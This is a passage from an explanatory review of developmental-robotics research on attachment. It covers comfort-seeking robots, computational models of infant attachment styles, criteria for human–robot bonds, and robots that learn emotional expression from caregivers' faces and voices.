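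This demonstrates that the rule works on a physical robot with a human's irregular timing. The equations for $\beta$ and $\tau$ guarantee that responsive care makes the robot needy, so that result is not a discovery. Hiolle and colleagues ran no comparison with a robot whose parameters stayed fixed. They also changed two arousal settings from the earlier experiments, so that arousal followed stimulation more closely and fell faster with comfort. The results of the third experiment therefore cannot be compared directly with those of the second.

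The change in that run takes effect only when some comfort arrives, because the trace rate and time window have no influence before then. While a person is ignoring the robot, its arousal rises with novelty and it searches for a face at the same threshold, whatever it has learned about that person. Neglect therefore makes the next bit of comfort last longer, but does not teach the robot to stop seeking comfort.

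### Does responsive care make infants needier?

The rule makes good sense for a household robot. Someone who keeps answering presumably doesn't mind being asked, and someone who keeps ignoring the robot would probably like it to manage alone. Hiolle and colleagues intended this kind of adaptation, and they point out that a person could also use it to steer what the robot learns. But they also cite attachment research as the inspiration for the rule, and as a model of attachment, the rule reverses the main relationship.

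Brief comfort has a lasting effect on the robot only after a period of neglect. The well-tended robot soon needs comfort again and spends less time exploring. By contrast, Ainsworth's secure infants, whose mothers had responded sensitively, explored freely. *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivators of attachment under active inference* (Cittern, Nolte and colleagues, 2018) describes such infants as quickly consoled and quick to return to exploring.

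The robot given consistently good care most resembles an ambivalent infant. Ambivalent infants explore less than other infants, remain preoccupied with the caregiver and take longer to console. But researchers associate that pattern in infants with care that swings between too little involvement and too much, whereas this robot's care was consistent. The neglected robot looks a little like an avoidant infant, since both go off exploring. However, avoidant infants are less calm than they look, and several studies have found raised heart rates and cortisol in them during the Strange Situation. The neglected robot has no such hidden stress, because it explores when its arousal is low and openly searches for a face whenever its arousal is high.

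The evidence about crying is more disputed. Hiolle and colleagues themselves write that insecurely attached children cry longer and more often. Silvia Bell and Ainsworth reported in 1972 that babies cried less by the end of their first year if their mothers had answered their cries promptly early in that year, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the robot's rule. Other psychologists criticised their methods, and in 1991 Hubbard and van IJzendoorn found that babies whose mothers more often ignored their crying in the early weeks later cried less often, which is closer to the robot's rule. Neither result shows whether the babies were secure, since a baby may cry less because it is content or because it has stopped expecting anyone to come.

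Researchers also disagree about how much a caregiver's behaviour matters. *Simulating variation in infant-caregiver attachment using reinforcement learning*, a 2025 conference paper by Zhou, Doyle and colleagues, describes a long dispute between psychologists who emphasise sensitive care and others who emphasise the infant's temperament. An easily distressed baby, for example, might stay close to its mother however well she treats it. The adaptive rule drew on a 1997 meta-analysis by De Wolff and van IJzendoorn, who found a modest correlation of about 0.24 between mothers' sensitivity and infants' security.

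A sensitive caregiver notices a signal, interprets it correctly and responds suitably as well as quickly. A Nao makes only one kind of request and accepts the same comfort every time, so its caregiver cannot misread it. The estimate $R$ captures whether comfort came, but not whether it was the right response.

The model would be closer to the standard theory if the trace rate rose with $R$ instead of falling. A robot that people had answered reliably would then be easy to reassure for a long time, and it would explore more. But a neglected robot would get very little relief from each touch and would keep pestering people who had shown that they did not want to help. A useful companion robot may therefore need a different rule from a good model of an infant.

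### Attachment styles in simulation

Other researchers have tried to reproduce Ainsworth's infant attachment types in simulated interactions. It helps to separate the modellers' assumptions from their results, since a simulation can produce three groups of infants simply because the modellers gave it three kinds of settings.

Dean Petters built simulated infants with competing goals, such as exploring and staying safe. The strongest goal at any moment determines what the infant does. Hiolle and colleagues describe two of the internal variables. Anxiety rises when a situation seems unfamiliar or unsafe, and warmth reflects positive contact with the caregiver. In the versions that Cittern and colleagues summarise, the infant adjusts its safe distance according to how long the caregiver takes to respond. Petters set how strong a signal must be for the caregiver to respond.

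He therefore supplied the goals, the way the infant adapts and the caregiver's sensitivity. The simulation produced a critical response threshold, with a secure relationship developing on one side and an insecure one on the other. This threshold was not programmed in, which makes it a more interesting result than the adaptive Nao's growing neediness. Avoidance required additional mechanisms. In one version, conflict suppressed the infant's goal of seeking security, and in another the infant took remembered rejections into account.

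Stevens and Zhang (2009), in *A Dynamic Systems Model of Infant Attachment*, worked at the level of physiology, with one equation for the infant's arousal, $A$, and one for the opioids, $O$, that comfort releases. As Hiolle reconstructs the model, the two change as follows:

$\dfrac{dA}{dt} = -\lambda O - \mu A + p_a N$

$\dfrac{dO}{dt} = -\lambda A - \mu O + p_c M$

Here $N$ stands for alarming events and $M$ for the caregiver's interventions. The parameters $p_a$ and $p_c$ set how strongly each acts, and $\mu$ is the rate at which both levels fade. Each level also reduces the other at a rate $\lambda$. Arousal therefore reduces comfort in Stevens and Zhang's infant, which it never does in the Nao, and the same cuddle produces less relief when the infant is already very upset.

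The strength of the infant's protest is $s_A A - s_C O$, where $s_A$ and $s_C$ are its sensitivities to arousal and to comfort. When Hiolle ran the equations with arousal weighted twice as heavily as comfort, the protest was stronger and lasted longer than with equal weights. Stevens and Zhang simulated the Strange Situation with different settings for the caregiver's style and the infant's temperament, and found ranges of settings that matched secure, anxious and avoidant infants. The course of each infant's distress emerges from the equations, but the types correspond to different settings, which according to Cittern and colleagues differed mainly in sensitivity to opioids and arousal. The model can therefore predict how an infant with a given chemistry would behave in the Strange Situation, but it explains less about how a year of care would produce that chemistry.

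Both models leave out disorganised attachment, a fourth type added after Ainsworth's three. Disorganised infants lack a coherent strategy. One might approach its mother eagerly and then sharply avoid her, or show fear of her. Researchers link this behaviour to maltreatment and to caregivers who are frightened or frightening, so that the infant fears the person it would run to for safety.

Cittern and colleagues set out to include this type using active inference, a theory in which an organism perceives, acts and learns so as to minimise free energy, which is high when its sensations are unlikely given what it expects. The sensations that matter most to the infant in their model are interoceptive, namely its levels of internal stress. The infant learns how approaching the caregiver tends to affect that stress and adapts its behaviour. The secure, avoidant and ambivalent patterns arise because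 caregivers differ in whether an approach lowers the infant's stress, raises it or affects it inconsistently.

The simulation also includes outward signals that can mislead. Psychologists who study mothers and infants have recorded "affective communication errors", in which a parent gives contradictory signals, for instance by inviting the baby closer while also rejecting it. Mothers of ambivalent and disorganised infants make more of these errors. In the simulation, when a caregiver always raises the infant's stress but gives no misleading cues, the infant learns to avoid the caregiver. If the same caregiver also gives misleading cues, the infant keeps approaching because it expects to learn something by doing so, and it never settles on a consistent way of behaving. With an inconsistent caregiver, misleading cues can instead help to organise the infant's behaviour into the ambivalent pattern.

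This explanation of disorganisation gives a reason why an infant might fail to form a strategy, rather than just labelling a range of model settings. It also yields a prediction that psychologists could test, about which kinds of communication error lead to ambivalence. However, the modellers chose the types of caregiver, the infant's preference for low stress and the form of the misleading signals. The available actions also matter in such models. Cittern and colleagues describe an earlier game-theoretic model in which ambivalent behaviour became the best choice for some infants only after its makers added a guarded form of approach that dampens both comfort and rejection.

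In a 2025 simulation by Zhou and colleagues, an infant lives on a line of ten cells with its caregiver fixed at one end. Exploring farther from the caregiver brings more reward but a greater risk of a hazard that distresses the infant, and the penalty for distress grows the longer it lasts. The infant can move left, move right or stay where it is, and it learns by trial and error, over 10,000 episodes of 500 steps, which move brings the most reward in each situation. One caregiver always comforts the infant when it comes to her cell, one always punishes it, and an inconsistent one comforts it on a tenth of the steps and otherwise ignores it. Zhou and colleagues combined these caregivers with nine levels of self-regulation, meaning the infant's chance of calming down unaided at each step, and trained ten infants for each of the 27 combinations.

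Infants that were poor at calming themselves behaved differently with each caregiver. Those with the comforting caregiver used her as a base for exploring, returning when distressed and then setting off again. Those with the inconsistent caregiver did much the same, but they had to wait beside her for comfort, so they spent more of their distressed time close to her. Those with the punishing caregiver kept away from her when distressed. The infants learned these habits from the rewards. The model has no equation like the Nao's adaptive rule, which makes the robot needier or bolder according to how a caregiver has treated it.

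The match with real infants is imperfect. The punished infants explored very cautiously even when they were happy, because getting distressed had such bad consequences for them, whereas avoidant infants in the Strange Situation keep exploring. Zhou and colleagues also chose the reward and hazard functions partly so that different caregivers could lead to different behaviour, although they report that many other functions produced a similar variety of behaviour.

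Infants that were good at calming themselves stayed far away and waited for their distress to pass, whichever caregiver they had. Several quite different combinations of infant and caregiver ended up with nearly the same average positions on the line, so an observer could not have worked out how a caregiver had treated an infant just from where the infant spent its time.

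## How do people respond to a robot that asks for comfort, and is the bond an attachment?

In the robot experiments described so far, an experimenter or a program supplied the care. But a robot that depends on comfort is of little use unless ordinary people are willing to comfort it. In the second half of their 2012 Aibo study, Hiolle and colleagues tested whether visitors to the London Science Museum would do so.

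### Museum visitors and a robot dog

Over three days, 21 adults aged 19 to 60 took turns on a children's play mat with the Aibo and some toys. Each spent three minutes with the needy robot and three with the independent one, and filled in a questionnaire after each. Half met the needy robot first. The experimenters didn't tell them how the two differed, but said that this was a "baby" robot exploring with its caregiver's help, and explained how it would ask for comfort and how to calm it.

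The visitors' average ratings, out of five, were as follows:

| | Needy | Independent | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 3.85 | 2.71 | Yes |
| Ease of interacting | 3.45 | 2.09 | Yes |
| Reactivity | 3.43 | 2.16 | Yes |
| Willingness to assist | 3.56 | 3.00 | Yes |
| Autonomy | 2.67 | 3.55 | Yes |
| Predictability | 2.93 | 2.47 | No |

The visitors clearly enjoyed the needy robot more, but it is less clear that they took better care of it. The sensors on its back recorded more touch on average, but the difference was not significant. A coder who did not know the hypotheses counted friendly gestures in the videos, such as stroking or beckoning, and negative ones, such as rough handling or holding the robot back. The needy robot received significantly fewer negative gestures, but the number of friendly gestures did not differ significantly between the two robots (p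 = 0.07). In *Exploring Emotional Connections*, a 2025 review of 30 studies, Mitchell and Jeon report that people gave the needy robot more care, which is a stronger claim than these data support.

Even the difference in negative gestures may have a mundane explanation. The coder counted a gesture as negative when someone kept picking the robot up because it had turned away. The independent robot stayed calm for longer after each stroke, so it probably turned away more often. Some visitors may have kept picking it up because they wanted to go on playing.

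The enjoyment ratings have a similar problem, because the needy robot asked for help more often but also reacted faster to whatever people did. Visitors may have liked feeling needed, or they may have preferred a robot that responded quickly. Hiolle and colleagues had expected both effects, and they concluded that consistent, quick reactions seemed crucial. They proposed also comparing these results with those for a robot that explores at random. Testing a robot that reacts just as quickly but never asks for comfort would also help.

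### A toddler robot and a number puzzle

Tanevska, Rea and colleagues (2020), in *A Socially Adaptable Framework for Human-Robot Interaction*, adapted the Hertfordshire design for iCub, a humanoid robot that played the part of a toddler. They dropped arousal and used only comfort to determine when the robot sought company. Comfort rose when iCub saw a face or felt a touch, and fell when it was alone. When comfort reached a lower limit, iCub called for attention. When it reached an upper limit, iCub withdrew by leaning away and looking down at its toys. Initially, comfort took about a minute and a half to reach the lower limit if iCub got no attention, or the upper limit if someone looked at it and touched it continuously.

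Unlike the fixed version, the adaptive version of iCub changed its own settings whenever it hit a limit. After two episodes of too little attention, it could stay alone for seven and a half minutes before calling again.

Twenty-six people aged 18 to 58 looked after each version of the robot for 12 minutes, and half started with the adaptive one. During the middle four minutes of each session, they also had to work on a number puzzle, so that the robot's calls would compete for their attention. iCub's few words were in Macedonian and were filtered until nobody could make them out, so that people would not think it understood speech.

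All but two people answered when iCub called. In the sessions with usable data, the robot hit a limit 68 times, 66 of them because it got too little attention rather than too much.

People felt closer to iCub after the first session than before they had met it, and whether they started with the adaptive or the fixed version made no significant difference. Most (77%) preferred the second session. Nearly half thought iCub was more interactive the second time, but they were evenly split between people who had the adaptive version in that session and people who had the fixed one. Familiarity seems to explain this better than adaptation, and 23% said they had learned how to interact with the robot.

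People had little chance to notice the adaptation, because the two versions were identical until iCub hit a limit, which happened only 1.42 times per session on average. Their behavior is more suggestive. People who started with the fixed version interacted with iCub far more during the second puzzle, when it was adaptive, than during the first, while those who started with the adaptive version behaved much the same during both. Tanevska and colleagues conclude that adaptation influenced people without their being aware of it. However, they had no version of iCub that never called, so they could not measure how much attention the calls themselves attracted.

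### Who is attached to whom?

Both experiments put the human in the parent's place. In Bowlby's theory, the infant is attached to the parent, and the parent responds by giving care. A museum visitor who loves looking after an Aibo is therefore showing something like parental care. However fond of the Aibo she becomes, she would be attached to it only if she turned to it for security.

In *An Attachment Framework for Human-Robot Interaction*, Rabb, Law and colleagues make this distinction and consider only robots that meet a person's needs. They acknowledge that the roles can reverse. Some designers make robots seem vulnerable so that they appeal to people's nurturing instincts, and a pet may both comfort its owner and depend on its owner for comfort.

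The direction of care may affect how strong a tie people report. Mitchell and Jeon describe a 2013 experiment in which Kim and colleagues had 60 adults interact with a Nao robot. Some adults cared for the robot, and the robot cared for the others. People reported more attachment when the robot cared for them. Neediness may therefore not be the best way for a robot to make people attached to it, although the researchers used a scale designed for consumer products, which may be a poor measure of attachment security. Mitchell and Jeon nevertheless list neediness among the traits associated with higher attachment scores, citing the Aibo study, in which visitors rated their enjoyment and willingness to help.

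### Four questions about a person's tie

In September 2026, Khan and Blagrove proposed a procedure for deciding what kind of tie a person has to a robot. They distinguish attachment, for which the criterion is security, from an "affective social bond", in which a particular partner helps to regulate the other's emotional and bodily state. For example, a person might have a smaller stress response when that partner is present. Both kinds of tie must also be selective, meaning that another partner of the same kind would not do as well.

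Their procedure has four questions:

1. **Is there a tie?** The person seeks contact voluntarily after the novelty has worn off, which takes at least a few weeks. She says that the robot matters to her, and an actual separation distresses her.
2. **Is it selective?** She prefers this robot to a matched alternative, ideally an identical unit with which she has no history.
3. **What does the robot regulate?** Its presence changes something measurable in her body, such as her cortisol or heart rate under stress, compared with its absence and with a matched alternative.
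4. **Does it provide security?** She seeks it out when something threatens her, and explores or persists with a hard task more readily when it is available.

Khan and Blagrove applied the questions to 16 entries from the published literature, with these results:

| Classification | Tie | Selective | Regulates | Security | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | Yes | Yes | Not required | Yes | 0 |
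| Affective social bond | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not shown | 0 |
| Affiliative preference | Yes | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | 1 |
| Affectional tie | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | 5 |
| Non-specific regulation | Not required | Not shown | Yes | Not shown | 3 |
| No relationship to classify | Not shown | – | – | – | 7 |

The only example of an affiliative preference comes from Aibo owners in Japan. After Sony stopped supporting the robot in 2014, some owners paid a third party to keep their own Aibo running rather than take a working replacement. Work by Belpaeme and colleagues is at the bottom of the table. Its title refers to "social bonds" between children and a robot, but its only evidence for a bond was one question about closeness.

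Nozawa and colleagues (2026) came closest to showing security. They gave families a robot for a week and found that children touched it more when separated from their mothers. The children sought the robot under stress, but the researchers didn't offer them a second one, so any robot of that kind might have worked. In general, the studies with the best bodily measurements were not the ones with the best evidence of lasting ties. No human–robot pair in the literature has met both requirements for a bond.

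Khan and Blagrove chose these studies as illustrations, without searching the literature systematically, and applied their first question inconsistently. Zhao and McEwen found that 18 of 19 families still had the same robot four years after a trial. Khan and Blagrove classify this as an affectional tie, even though nobody had taken the robot away to see whether the families minded. Tanaka and colleagues watched toddlers with a robot for five months, but Khan and Blagrove classify their study as showing no relationship, partly because it did not assess distress at separation. The label "no relationship to classify" therefore often means that the study did not check for one.

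The requirement for bodily regulation is also open to question. Khan and Blagrove include it because selectivity is easy to fake. A robot that remembers a user's name and history will seem like a particular individual, but a company can copy that persona into another machine. They argue that a copied persona cannot produce a change in the user's body that depends on one specific robot. But if the user doesn't know about the swap, the copy may well calm her just as much. They suggest an experiment that could test this, in which people choose between identical robots after researchers move the interaction history from one to the other.

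Neither the museum study nor the iCub study is among the 16 entries. By the same rules, both would fall under "no relationship to classify", because people spent six minutes with the Aibos and 24 with iCub.

### Should weaker ties count as attachment?

Rabb and colleagues propose a spectrum rather than a sharp line, based on four features of attachment: a secure base, a safe haven, seeking closeness, and distress at separation. A strong attachment has all four to a high degree, while a weak one has only some of them, or very little of each. People's ties to pets, places, treasured objects and God can all go on this spectrum.

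Rabb and colleagues also divide the two functions, secure base and safe haven, into parts that a robot might or might not supply. A secure base can meet physical and intellectual needs, connect a person with others, and be reliably available, while a safe haven can soothe pain or emotional distress. A Roomba vacuum cleaner meets one physical need and is always available, and some owners were upset when they had to send theirs away for repair. Paro, a therapeutic robot seal, offers emotional comfort and gets care-home residents talking to each other. Rabb and colleagues found no robot that supplied every part of a secure base.

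Mitchell and Jeon adopt this spectrum because a strict definition would exclude most of what people feel towards robots. They argue that even weak ties matter because they can affect how satisfied people are with a robot and how much they use it. A household robot may need only a weak attachment to be effective, while a therapeutic robot may need a stronger one.

Khan and Blagrove agree that weak ties are common and worth studying, but they think such ties need their own names. Using a single scale means assuming that the parts of a relationship increase together. Research on humans and other animals suggests that these parts can vary separately. One partner might reduce stress without being preferred to others, and another might be preferred without providing any security. Two such ties could get the same middling score despite having almost nothing in common.

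This seems the stronger argument, at least where researchers want to draw on attachment theory. The theory predicts what people do under threat and how boldly they explore, and those predictions do not follow from fondness. A spectrum that reported the four features separately would avoid much of the problem, and would then differ from Khan and Blagrove's classification mainly in using the word "attachment".

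Both sides find the current evidence poor. All 30 studies in Mitchell and Jeon's review relied at least partly on participants' own reports, and 16 finished within a day. Mitchell and Jeon recommend a version of the Strange Situation for adults and robots, with a challenging task, a source of stress, and a separation followed by a reunion. This would test for security, but testing for selectivity would also require a second, matched robot.

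Such experiments can harm participants if the tie is real. Mitchell and Jeon describe a study by Yamazaki and colleagues in which 13 older people (average age 83) lived with a small humanoid robot. Some felt lonely for more than a month after the researchers took it away. Khan and Blagrove point out that ending a tie can do the most harm in studies long enough to establish one. They advise against deliberately separating children or care-home residents from their robots, and suggest studying separations that happen anyway.

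### Is the robot attached to the person?

Khan and Blagrove explicitly exclude attachment in the robot itself from their procedure. Applying their questions to the robot, with its internal variables in place of physiological measures, therefore extends their work, and they might not accept the answers.

The 2014 Nao barely has a tie in their sense. Its arousal rises in response to novelty, not to someone leaving, so it stays calm when alone with familiar toys. iCub comes closer to distress at separation, since its comfort falls whenever nobody is there and it eventually calls out, but neither robot can report whether a person matters to it.

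The Nao does not meet the selectivity criterion for attachment, because any face or touch will soothe it. If a stranger took over halfway through a run and responded at the same moments, the robot would behave toward her exactly as it had toward the first person.

The Nao does better on the other two questions. A person's attention lowers its arousal, so the closest classification would be non-specific regulation. Like an attached infant, it also seeks comfort and then explores again, which fits the pattern of a safe haven and a secure base. Khan and Blagrove would not count this as security, because they define security as something only a particular figure can provide, and the Nao has no such figure.

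To become selective, a robot would have to recognise individuals, remember them after being switched off, and keep a separate history for each. The adaptive Nao kept a single estimate of how responsive people were. With one estimate per person, it could search for the person who had helped most reliably and draw more comfort from her than from a stranger giving the same touch. But its designers could not simply apply the existing adaptive rule to each person, because that rule makes comfort fade fastest when care has been most responsive.

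The history should record more than time spent together. Khan and Blagrove cite an early study in which infants did not reliably prefer the person who did most of their routine care. They also mention a step towards selectivity in robots. In a 2024 model by Maroto-Gómez and colleagues, simulated oxytocin, vasopressin and dopamine change a robot's social behaviour according to its history with a particular user.

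A partner-preference test could show whether such a robot had become selective. In the animal version, researchers place an animal between a familiar partner and a stranger, let it go to either, and record how long it spends beside each. In a robot version, one person would look after the robot for several days. She and a stranger would then stand on either side of it, at equal distances, while the experimenters put unfamiliar objects in front of it. Both people would respond to the robot in the same way and swap sides between trials. The experimenters would record which person the robot turned to first, how long it stayed with each, and how much its arousal fell when each touched it in the same way. The 2014 Nao should show no preference once the swaps had evened out any effect of position.

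A programmer could make a robot pass this test by coding in a preference for one face. To rule that out, experimenters should start with two identical robots and have a different person look after each. If the preference is learned, each robot should come to prefer its own caregiver. Experimenters could also swap the robots' memories and see whether the preferences moved with them, which nobody can do with infants.

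Under Khan and Blagrove's classification, even a clear preference would count only as affiliative. To show security as well, the robot would have to seek out its own caregiver when its arousal was high and explore less when she left the room, even if the stranger stayed to comfort it.

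## Can a robot learn what its internal states mean from a caregiver's face and voice?

Hiolle and colleagues' Nao robot calms down when it detects a face, whether smiling or scowling, because its designers decided in advance how a face would affect it. An infant has the harder problem of connecting the smile it sees on its mother with the pleasure it feels when it smiles, without ever having seen its own face.

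When a baby smiles or grimaces, caregivers tend to make the same face back, often exaggerated. Developmental psychologists treat this habit as part of "intuitive parenting". If the baby is pleased when it smiles, it sees a smile while feeling pleasure, so it has a chance to learn to associate the two.

### Learning from a copied smile

Watanabe, Ogino and Asada (2007), in *Mapping Facial Expression to Internal States Based on Intuitive Parenting*, built this idea into an infant robot. The robot's internal state is a point on a plane with two axes, pleasure and arousal. The psychologist James Russell had proposed that every emotional state fits on such a plane. Excited joy, for example, is high on both axes, while contentment is high in pleasure but low in arousal.

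Training works as follows:

1. Something outside the robot changes its internal state, say towards pleasure.
2. The robot shows the expression that goes with that state. Watanabe and colleagues took the expressions from psychological research, so the robot does not have to learn them.
3. A human caregiver copies the expression or exaggerates it.
4. The robot films the caregiver's face and uses stored information to sort it into a category.
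5. The robot strengthens the connection between that category and its own current state.

The last step uses Hebbian learning, which strengthens a connection whenever both ends of it are active together. In its simplest form the rule is

$\Delta w = \eta \, x \, y$

where $x$ is the activity of the unit for the face, $y$ is the activity of the unit for the internal state, $w$ is the strength of the connection between them, and $\eta$ is a small constant. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.1 and an active unit has the value 1. Ten copied smiles while the robot is pleased will strengthen the link between smiles and pleasure by 1. One mistaken frown will strengthen the link between frowns and pleasure by only 0.1. The robot needs no concept of a match, since it simply learns whichever pairing it meets most often.

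After training, the same connections work in the other direction. A person smiles first, the sight of the smile moves the robot's state towards pleasure, and the robot smiles. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2018) writes in *Empathy is not in our genes* that the trained robot responded to laughter, smiling and frowning with matching expressions and internal states. These expressions are broad and very different from one another, so the result shows that the method works in an easy case. Asada regards this kind of learning as a step from emotional contagion towards affective empathy.

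### When the caregiver's face goes still

A baby who has come to expect a responsive face should be upset when the face stops responding. Psychologists test this with the still-face experiment. A caregiver plays normally with an infant, suddenly holds a blank face, and later starts playing again. During the blank phase, infants clap or reach out to get the adult's attention back. Their heart rate rises and they look away. They also react when a stranger's face goes still, but not when an object stops moving.

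Ogino, Nishikawa and Asada (2013), in *A motivation model for interaction between parent and child*, tried to reproduce the reaction with an animated baby on a laptop. They gave it a need for relatedness, meaning a sense of closeness to someone, which the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci count among three basic human needs (the others are autonomy and competence). The agent's relatedness is a number that grows when the agent and its partner are in similar emotional states:

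$rel(t) = 0.994 \times rel(t-1) + 0.025 \times sim(t)$

The agent calculates the similarity, $sim$, by multiplying its own arousal by its partner's, doing the same for pleasure, and adding the results. The score is positive when both are pleased or both are miserable. A partner with a blank face counts as zero on both axes, so the similarity is zero whatever the agent's own state.

Relatedness also determines how much a blank face matters, through a variable for stress:

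$str(t) = rel(t) \times e^{-5 \, sim(t)}$

Stress raises the agent's arousal and is weighted four times as heavily as novelty. If relatedness is 1 and similarity is 0.5, stress is 0.08, but it rises to 1 if the partner's face then goes blank. For an agent with a relatedness of 0.1, the same blank face produces a stress of 0.1.

To teach the agent to read his face, the experimenter first copied its expressions, much as in the 2007 study, and the agent stored 25 images of him, each with the state it was in at the time. It could then estimate his emotion by finding the stored image most like the current camera image. The test lasted six minutes. For two minutes the experimenter waved a red object, looked surprised, and began to laugh once the agent looked surprised too. For the next two minutes he kept still with a blank face, and then he played again.

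Relatedness reached its maximum of 1.0 after 118 seconds. When the experimenter's face went blank, the agent's arousal rose sharply, its pleasure fell, and it became much more likely to wave its arms. Relatedness fell to 0.33 over the course of the blank phase and recovered afterwards. This resembles what infants do.

The need for relatedness explains only part of the drop in pleasure. Relatedness adds to the agent's pleasure directly and also lets the agent catch the partner's pleasure. With a blank-faced partner, the direct contribution shrinks and the caught pleasure falls to zero, but neither can go negative. The agent cries when its pleasure drops below zero, which requires another term that Ogino and colleagues call expectancy. This term tracks whether the partner's pleasure is rising or falling, weighted by how likely the agent is to act. Its coefficient is 40, compared with 0.45 for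 relatedness. The agent therefore cries because pleasure it had come to expect is disappearing. According to the equations, this effect should wear off during a long blank phase, once there is no pleasure left to lose.

Ogino and colleagues call the arm-waving "appealing", but in their settings for the infant it depends only on the infant's own arousal. The probability of waving is 20% when arousal is 0, 57% at 0.5 and 88% at 1. An agent that was merely excited would wave just as much, and whether waving has brought anyone back before has no effect.

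Ogino and colleagues acknowledge that their agent does not look away as infants do, which may be how infants reduce their stress. They made only a qualitative comparison between its behaviour and that of infants, and they describe a single session with one of the experimenters.

They also paired the infant with a simulated parent, so they could vary the parent's behaviour in ways that would be cruel or impossible with a real family. In these simulations, each agent could read the other's emotions perfectly.

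| Parent's behaviour | Infant's relatedness |
|---|---|
| Responds normally | Rises to 1 and stays there |
| Responds normally, goes still, then resumes | Rises to 1, falls, recovers |
| Responds emotionally but repeats one action | Reaches 0.1, then declines |
| Shows random emotions and actions | Stays low |
| Never develops relatedness itself | Reaches about 0.2 and stays there |

In this model, a parent has to be both interesting and responsive. The random parent was lively enough to interest the infant, but its emotions were unrelated to the infant's. The repetitive parent responded to the infant but bored it, so there was little arousal to share.

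Counterintuitively, a parent who starts out delighted, with pleasure set to 1, does worse, because the infant is not yet delighted and their states do not match. Ogino and colleagues point out that real parents are strongly attached to the relationship from the beginning and suggest adding a term for the parent's wish to interact.

### Baby talk and a low battery

Neither of these robots has internal states about its own body. In Ogino and colleagues' training phase, a blue object or a key press triggered the agent's expressions. Angelica Lim and Hiroshi Okuno at Kyoto University instead based the emotions of their robot MEI ("multimodal emotional intelligence") on its physical condition.

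Damasio describes feelings as expressions of human flourishing or distress. In *Robots grow up* (Robohub, 2016), Lim proposes that a robot flourishes when its battery and motors are in order and its temperature is normal, and is in distress when something is wrong, such as a low battery or a hot motor. The robot has to learn how these conditions sound when someone expresses them.

The robot's teachers used motherese, the sing-song speech that adults use with babies. Until about three months, infants hear mostly comforting voices, which are slow and sound rather sad. By six months they hear more praise, which sounds happy. Scolding, which sounds angry, becomes common around nine months, when babies start to crawl and get into things.

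MEI describes a voice by its speed, intensity, irregularity and extent. These four features also apply to a gesture or a walk, so what it learns from voices can carry over to movement. In *The MEI Robot*, Lim and Okuno (2014) showed that a model trained only on voices could recognise happiness, sadness and fear in the way people walk. People who watched MEI speak, gesture and walk could reliably recognise its happiness and sadness.

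The next version learned from caregivers. People spoke to MEI in comforting or approving baby talk, and it synchronised its own voice and movements with theirs. Meanwhile, it built a statistical model of the voices it heard in each physical state, distress or flourishing. Afterwards, it associated new happy voices with flourishing 90% of the time and new sad voices with distress 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After training on baby talk meant to get an infant's attention, it could also recognise fear in adult voices.

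Lim and Okuno (2015), in *Developing Robot Emotions through Interaction with Caregivers*, report that the groupings MEI formed from motherese (baby talk) resembled adult happiness and sadness. The step to adult voices is impressive because MEI had heard only motherese in training. They count this as evidence that people develop emotional behaviour through experience. More directly, it is evidence that motherese contains enough information to learn from, which must be true for that theory to hold.

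What MEI learns depends on how people treat it. According to Robohub, a robot that people comforted when it was in distress later expressed distress with a slow voice and slow movements, like sadness, while one that people scolded expressed it intensely and aggressively, like anger.

A comforted robot that learns by association will link soothing voices with distress, because it hears them mainly when something is wrong. A baby hears them at the same times, yet they calm the baby. Hiolle and colleagues avoided this problem by programming comfort to lower arousal. To learn the connection for itself, a robot would have to notice both that the voice and its distress occur together and that the distress tends to subside after the voice begins.

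Lim and Yalçin (2026), in *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, ask how a robot with a low battery differs from a robot that feels bad about having a low battery. They think a pre-programmed table of bad conditions and reactions is not enough. They propose routing all such conditions through one central hub, modelled on the insula, a brain region that monitors the body and is also active when people empathise. The robot would learn what to connect to the hub by living among people. They describe MEI as a basic version of this, and say that fuller emotional development would take much more learning from the ground up. Large language models have become good at writing empathic replies, but they learned this from text, without connecting the words to any bodily state.

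### Are people born with emotional matching?

In these experiments, the robots learn to match people's emotions. Many researchers believe that humans are born doing this. Frans de Waal and Stephanie Preston, for example, hold that evolution favoured animals that respond to distress with distress, because they took better care of their young. *Empathy, Imitation, and the Social Brain* describes a proposal about imitation by Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore, that the brain represents the acts it sees and the acts it performs in a common format, which would let a baby copy a facial expression without ever having seen its own face.

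Heyes disagrees, arguing that the automatic matching behind emotional contagion comes from ordinary associative learning, the kind that taught Pavlov's dogs to salivate at a bell. On her account, a person learns to connect the outward signs of an emotion with the feeling by repeatedly experiencing them together. For example, a distressed baby hears itself cry, and people in a football crowd see each other wince when they are all disappointed. Babies cannot see their own faces, so to connect facial expressions with feelings they depend on other people, above all caregivers who imitate them.

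Caregivers imitate babies often. Heyes cites studies in which Western infants spent about 65% of their waking hours face to face with caregivers. Infant and caregiver matched each other's behaviour about once a minute, and 79% of the time the caregiver was copying the infant. A baby who is awake for ten hours a day would therefore be copied about 300 times, although not all of the copied behaviours are emotional expressions. Mothers also copy anger and sadness, so babies can learn about unpleasant emotions too.

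The best evidence for an inborn ability would be newborns who match other people before they have had time to learn. Meltzoff and Moore reported in 1977 that newborns imitate facial gestures. But when Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested more than 100 infants on 11 gestures, at four ages between one and nine weeks, they found no evidence of imitation. Newborns do reliably cry when they hear another newborn cry. Heyes replies that newborns have already heard themselves cry by then, and that they respond less to the cries of older babies, which sound less like their own. Her theory also predicts that a newborn's own recorded cries should have the strongest effect. One study found this, but another found the opposite. Heyes explains the second result by the fact that the babies had heard their own cries just 30 seconds earlier, so the sound was no longer new.

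Adults can also unlearn the matching quickly. In a 1982 experiment by Basil Englis and colleagues, people repeatedly experienced something pleasant while watching another person in distress. After 16 trials, their faces and bodily responses showed either indifference to the other person's emotions or the opposite emotion. This supports Heyes's view that experience can change the matching, but it does not rule out an inborn tendency that later learning can override.

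Heyes cites both Watanabe's robot and MEI as dramatic proof that learned matching can work. Watanabe's robot answers one objection to her theory, that nobody could learn to match a face without seeing their own. The robot never saw its own face, yet it learned to match faces with a simple learning rule and a cooperative adult. This shows that Heyes's explanation of infants is possible, but it doesn't make the inborn explanation any less likely. An engineer could also build Meltzoff and Moore's common format into a robot, which would then match faces from the moment it was switched on.

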